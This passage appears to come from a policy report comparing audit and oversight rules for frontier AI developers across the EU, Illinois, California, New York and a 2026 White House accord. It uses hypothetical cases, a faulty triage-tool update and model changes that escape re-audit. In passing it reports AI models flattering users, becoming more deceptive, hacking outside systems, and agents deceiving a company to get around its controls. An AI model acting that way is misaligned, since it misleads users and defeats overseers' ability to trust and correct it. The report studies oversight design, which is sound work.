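Signatories to the Code agree to keep collecting evidence after release. The Code suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and analysis of usage records that protects privacy. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it is available. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules on testing and publication.

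This access is almost the reverse of METR's at OpenAI. Evaluators under the Code can query the model but have no right to interview the people who released it or read their messages.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reason to think that this argument no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools, a serious incident or evidence that the original tests were unsound. If the signatory plans the change itself, it must finish the update before making the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

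This is the closest that EU law comes to an audit finding that expires. A successor would usually be released before the six months ended, so the triggers matter more than the schedule. But the company decides whether a trigger has occurred. If it expected a change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with the update that made its model flatter users, it would see no need to revise its report, even if the change was dangerous.

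**External evaluation before release.** Signatories must have qualified external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A company may skip the tests if it cannot find suitable evaluators after a proper search, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify as such, the new model must score no higher on relevant short benchmarks and have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. This comparison is useful because an assessor can check the scores. But it is better at detecting new abilities than changes in behaviour, since a model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable, and the company may not yet know about the difference.

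**Safety culture.** The Code asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders who communicate the company's safety rules clearly, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys that show whether people feel able to raise concerns. These resemble the traits that US nuclear inspectors look for. But the company runs the surveys and judges the results, and it can rely on internal auditors to check its risk management. At Boeing, only interviews by outsiders showed that employees did not trust the company's own reporting site.

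### Who signed and what the AI Office can enforce

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Only official European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, so signing does not create one. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

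Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine these providers for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It cannot fine a company for failing to follow the Code's advice, for example on anonymous surveys, if the company meets its legal duties by other means.

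The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. If a company settles a case by making binding commitments, the AI Office can reopen the case after "a material change in any of the facts" behind the decision. These powers would suit an organisational assessment well, but they depend on a suspected breach or a specific supervisory task. They also cover only premises inside the EU, and many of the decisions an assessor would want to examine are made in California.

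### A triage error traced from the hospital

Suppose today's rules still apply in March 2029, and a hospital uses an AI tool that reads nurses' notes and sorts emergency patients by urgency. A software company built the tool on another company's general-purpose model and began selling it that winter.

On 5 March the model's developer releases an update under the same name. The tool now misreads an abbreviation that nurses use for chest pain. On 12 March it gives a man with a heart attack a low priority. He waits three hours and suffers lasting damage. A doctor reviewing the case on 14 March notices the low priority, and the hospital tells the software company.

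The company must report the injury by 29 March, or sooner if it establishes the cause. If the AI authority receives the report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. That deadline could fall on 5 April, a month after the update. At 200 emergency patients a day, the faulty tool would have handled about 6,200 patients by then, unless somebody had acted earlier.

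Good monitoring under Article 72 could have prevented the injury. Suppose the tool normally marks 90% of chest-pain patients as urgent, and the figure falls to 70% after the update. With 20 such patients a day, the company would expect 54 patients marked urgent in three days but would see about 42. Chance typically moves that count by only 2 or 3, so the company could have spotted the fault by the evening of 7 March. It would have needed the hospital's data and a reason to track chest pain separately.

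Whether an outside auditor hears about the injury depends mainly on how the company sells the tool.

| Question | Certified medical device | AI system that is not a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it before sale? | A notified body | The software company |
| Who receives the report of the injury? | The medical device authority | The AI market surveillance authority |
| Does an outside auditor hear of it? | The notified body is entitled to see the report | There is no auditor |
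| When is the next outside audit? | Within a year | None is due |

In the first case, the AI Act requires a second report only if the incident also breached fundamental rights. The notified body can ask at its next audit why the company let a new model into the tool without testing it. In the second case, the authority may investigate the injury, but nobody outside the company regularly checks how it handles updates. If the model's developer also sold the tool and the tool was not a medical device, the report would go to the AI Office instead of the national authority.

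The hospital can switch the tool off, and the software company can go back to the earlier model if it is still available, but only the developer can correct the update. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the developer will provide. If the model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it may know nothing about the patient unless the software company tells it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes the reporting form, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

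The evaluators who tested the model under the Code are the least likely to hear about a serious incident at a hospital. They were looking for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and no rule requires anyone to send them reports from hospitals. An auditor conducting a living audit of the developer would need a contract requiring the developer to forward every serious incident report immediately, including reports from businesses that built products on its model.

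## American audit rules and pledges of 2026

European law lets most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves, and no American state required outside audits of frontier AI developers until July 2026, when Illinois made them compulsory. That September, six large companies promised President Donald Trump that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

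The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

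Every year the company must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with this part of the Act. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor has to examine them only where the company's framework covers them. For example, the Act requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, but no auditor has to ask whether employees trust it, and outsiders found that Boeing's employees did not trust theirs.

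Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule insufficient on its own. The Act doesn't expressly forbid a firm from auditing controls it helped design, but the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit clause doesn't mention interviews or model tests. An auditor could argue that interviews are necessary because the report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. This review of controls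 is the closest the Act comes to an organisational assessment, and it might have exposed the deputy in the invented certificate who could not block a release.

Employees who talk to the auditor have uncertain protection. The Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not include outside auditors among these recipients. The Act would be little help to someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.

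Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The Act entitles these officials only to the redacted copy, though another clause implies that they may sometimes hold a full one. Unlike METR's terms at Anthropic, the Act does not give auditors a right to disclose whether their findings depended on hidden evidence.

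A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3%. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires its auditor in 2028 may not publish a report until 2029.

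### How a company could pass after its models had changed

A company must publish a new safety report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But the company decides, in its own framework, what counts as substantial.

Suppose a company's framework counts a modification as substantial only if further training uses more than 5% of the computing power used in the original training. In February 2029, an auditor concludes that the company has complied. In April, the company loosens a filter that had blocked too many harmless biology questions. In July, it connects the model to software that plans laboratory experiments. In October, it trains the model to be more persistent at long tasks, using 2% of the original computing power.

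Together these changes could make the model much more useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. But none of them is substantial under the framework, so the company publishes no new report. When the auditor returns in February 2030, the company has applied its definition correctly and passes again. Both audits could be accurate even if no outsider had tested the changed model.

The Act calls for recommendations on how the company can comply better, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that judging the rules themselves is outside the job, though a conscientious one might still object to the definition. Publishing the framework provides some restraint, because critics can read it and complain about a loose definition.

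Yearly audits are also too slow for changes that clearly count. If a company released a major model every 110 days, the next audit would come six months after each release on average, and by then a newer model would usually have replaced the one released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, which would shorten that delay.

Between audits, Illinois relies on what companies report. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths, injuries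 or billion-dollar losses. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of these reports triggers a new audit. The one document that lapses under the Act when the facts change is a registration form listing the company's owners and contacts. A company that fails to renew it can be liable for $1,000 a day.

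### Published frameworks in California and New York

Illinois took much of its law from California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions, thresholds and requirements. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance except for the audits. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

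*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's law. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check what they disclose. This approach responds to the risk that early rules could entrench bad policies while late ones could leave people unprotected, and the disclosures provide evidence for better rules later.

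The Carnegie report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. An Illinois auditor would be able to check whether a company had tested every model before release, as it promised. A reader in California can see the promise, but has to rely on the company or an official investigation to find out whether it was kept.

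### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, although reports from December list SpaceX in place of xAI. The name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice but not the accord.

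Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four commitments:

- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
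- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third commitment would have outsiders check whether a company's monitoring works, which the Illinois law does not explicitly require. This is useful because a monitor can become less reliable when the model changes. But the accord does not specify how often outsiders should check, what they must publish, or what happens to their findings when a model changes.

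It also focuses more on controls than on the people who run them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor who tested only whether alarms went off could miss that kind of failure. To find it, the auditor would have to trace a warning from the employee who raised it to the managers who dismissed it. The board committee would be the obvious place to report the finding.

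The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### The December deadlines

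The September accord contained no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
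| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

There is no date for finishing an audit and no clear penalty for missing any deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor.

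Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to use. An auditor hired at the deadline would have only 31 days before the board committee was due to meet. Even an AAL-1 audit, the lightest in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, takes a few weeks to a few months, so most committees will probably review compliance without a finished audit.

It is unclear who counts as an external auditor. METR has had staff inside Anthropic since October, but it takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so Anthropic has not hired it in the usual sense. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This may be efficient, but the Forum has favoured leaving developers in control of outside assessments.

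The accord mentions that later laws might make its commitments compulsory. If those laws were federal, companies might be able to follow them instead of the Illinois rules, because the Illinois Act accepts compliance with equivalent federal requirements that include independent audits. The accord itself would not qualify because its commitments are voluntary.

### How the rules compare with a living audit

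| Instrument | Organisational assessment | Event-triggered review | Behavioural monitoring | Expiry of findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Partial: yearly outside audit of compliance and internal controls | No outside review; the company reports on new models and critical incidents | No outside tests required; the company reports on internal-use risks, usually every three months | None | Summary and redacted audit report within 30 days |
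| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside audit | No outside review; the company reports serious incidents | Left to the company | None | The company's framework |
| White House accord | Partial: outside check of controls, at no set interval | None in the accord; the task force separately asked for incident reports | By the company, with an outside check that it works | None | Not required |

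Customers would learn most from the Illinois audits, because only that law requires companies to publish the auditor's report. The accord is more ambitious about monitoring, but customers may never learn what the auditors concluded. Under any of these rules, a company could keep citing a favourable finding after changing the model.

### Who may audit and who checks the auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but no official has to approve them. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, that the accord has no such requirements. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired a firm to read documents for three weeks and the other let a team investigate for six months.

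Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of assessors' quality. Desai also wants accreditation where appropriate, in which an outside body confirms that a firm is competent and impartial. The gap Desai describes is real, but Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Non-profits such as METR, which have more experience inside frontier companies, might struggle with a scheme designed for commercial auditors.

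Desai also argues that a good audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and controls. A new joint service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the certification provider AIUC combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is a modest commercial version of both halves of a living audit, although quarterly tests would be too slow to catch many changes.

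Some states have started to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bans unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Illinois requires frontier audits but has no register of auditors. California doesn't require those audits, but a firm that conducts them at a company's California offices may have to register there.

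The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill, expects auditors' reputations to keep them honest. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, but the risk of ruin did not stop the firm from approving them. Official approval is no guarantee either, since TÜV Rheinland had it throughout the years it missed the fraud at PIP. A register would be a stronger check if someone repeated a sample of the audits and could remove firms that missed what they should have found.

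Finding people to do that may be difficult. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move was improper, but a regulator looking for experts with no ties to the industry would have few to choose from.

A competent and independent auditor can still be asked to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that badly designed assessments could overlook the main causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. It gave the example of New York City's audits of hiring tools, which seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois audits are also narrow. They cover only catastrophic risks, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its chatbot was flattering people in a mental health crisis.

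### Whether to wait for standards

The outside audit requirement was contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. There is a serious case for waiting to make audits compulsory. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Illinois Act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for deciding whether a frontier model is safe. Compulsory audits could therefore produce official-looking approvals based on weak tests, and companies might resist better methods once they had paid to satisfy the old ones.

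Illinois requires auditors to check whether the company followed its published rules, which they can already do. The objection would be strong against a law that made them certify models as safe, which is harder. The greater danger is that a company will advertise a clean compliance report as proof that its models are safe, and that customers will believe it.

Some faults in standards show up only in use, so waiting would not necessarily produce good ones. FedRAMP was still correcting its approach to monitoring after 15 years. The delay until 2028 gives California's working groups some time, and the Illinois Act allows for corrections. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must report every year on critical incidents and recommend any changes the law needs. The agency may not learn much from the audits in time for its first report, because some companies may not have finished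 one by then.
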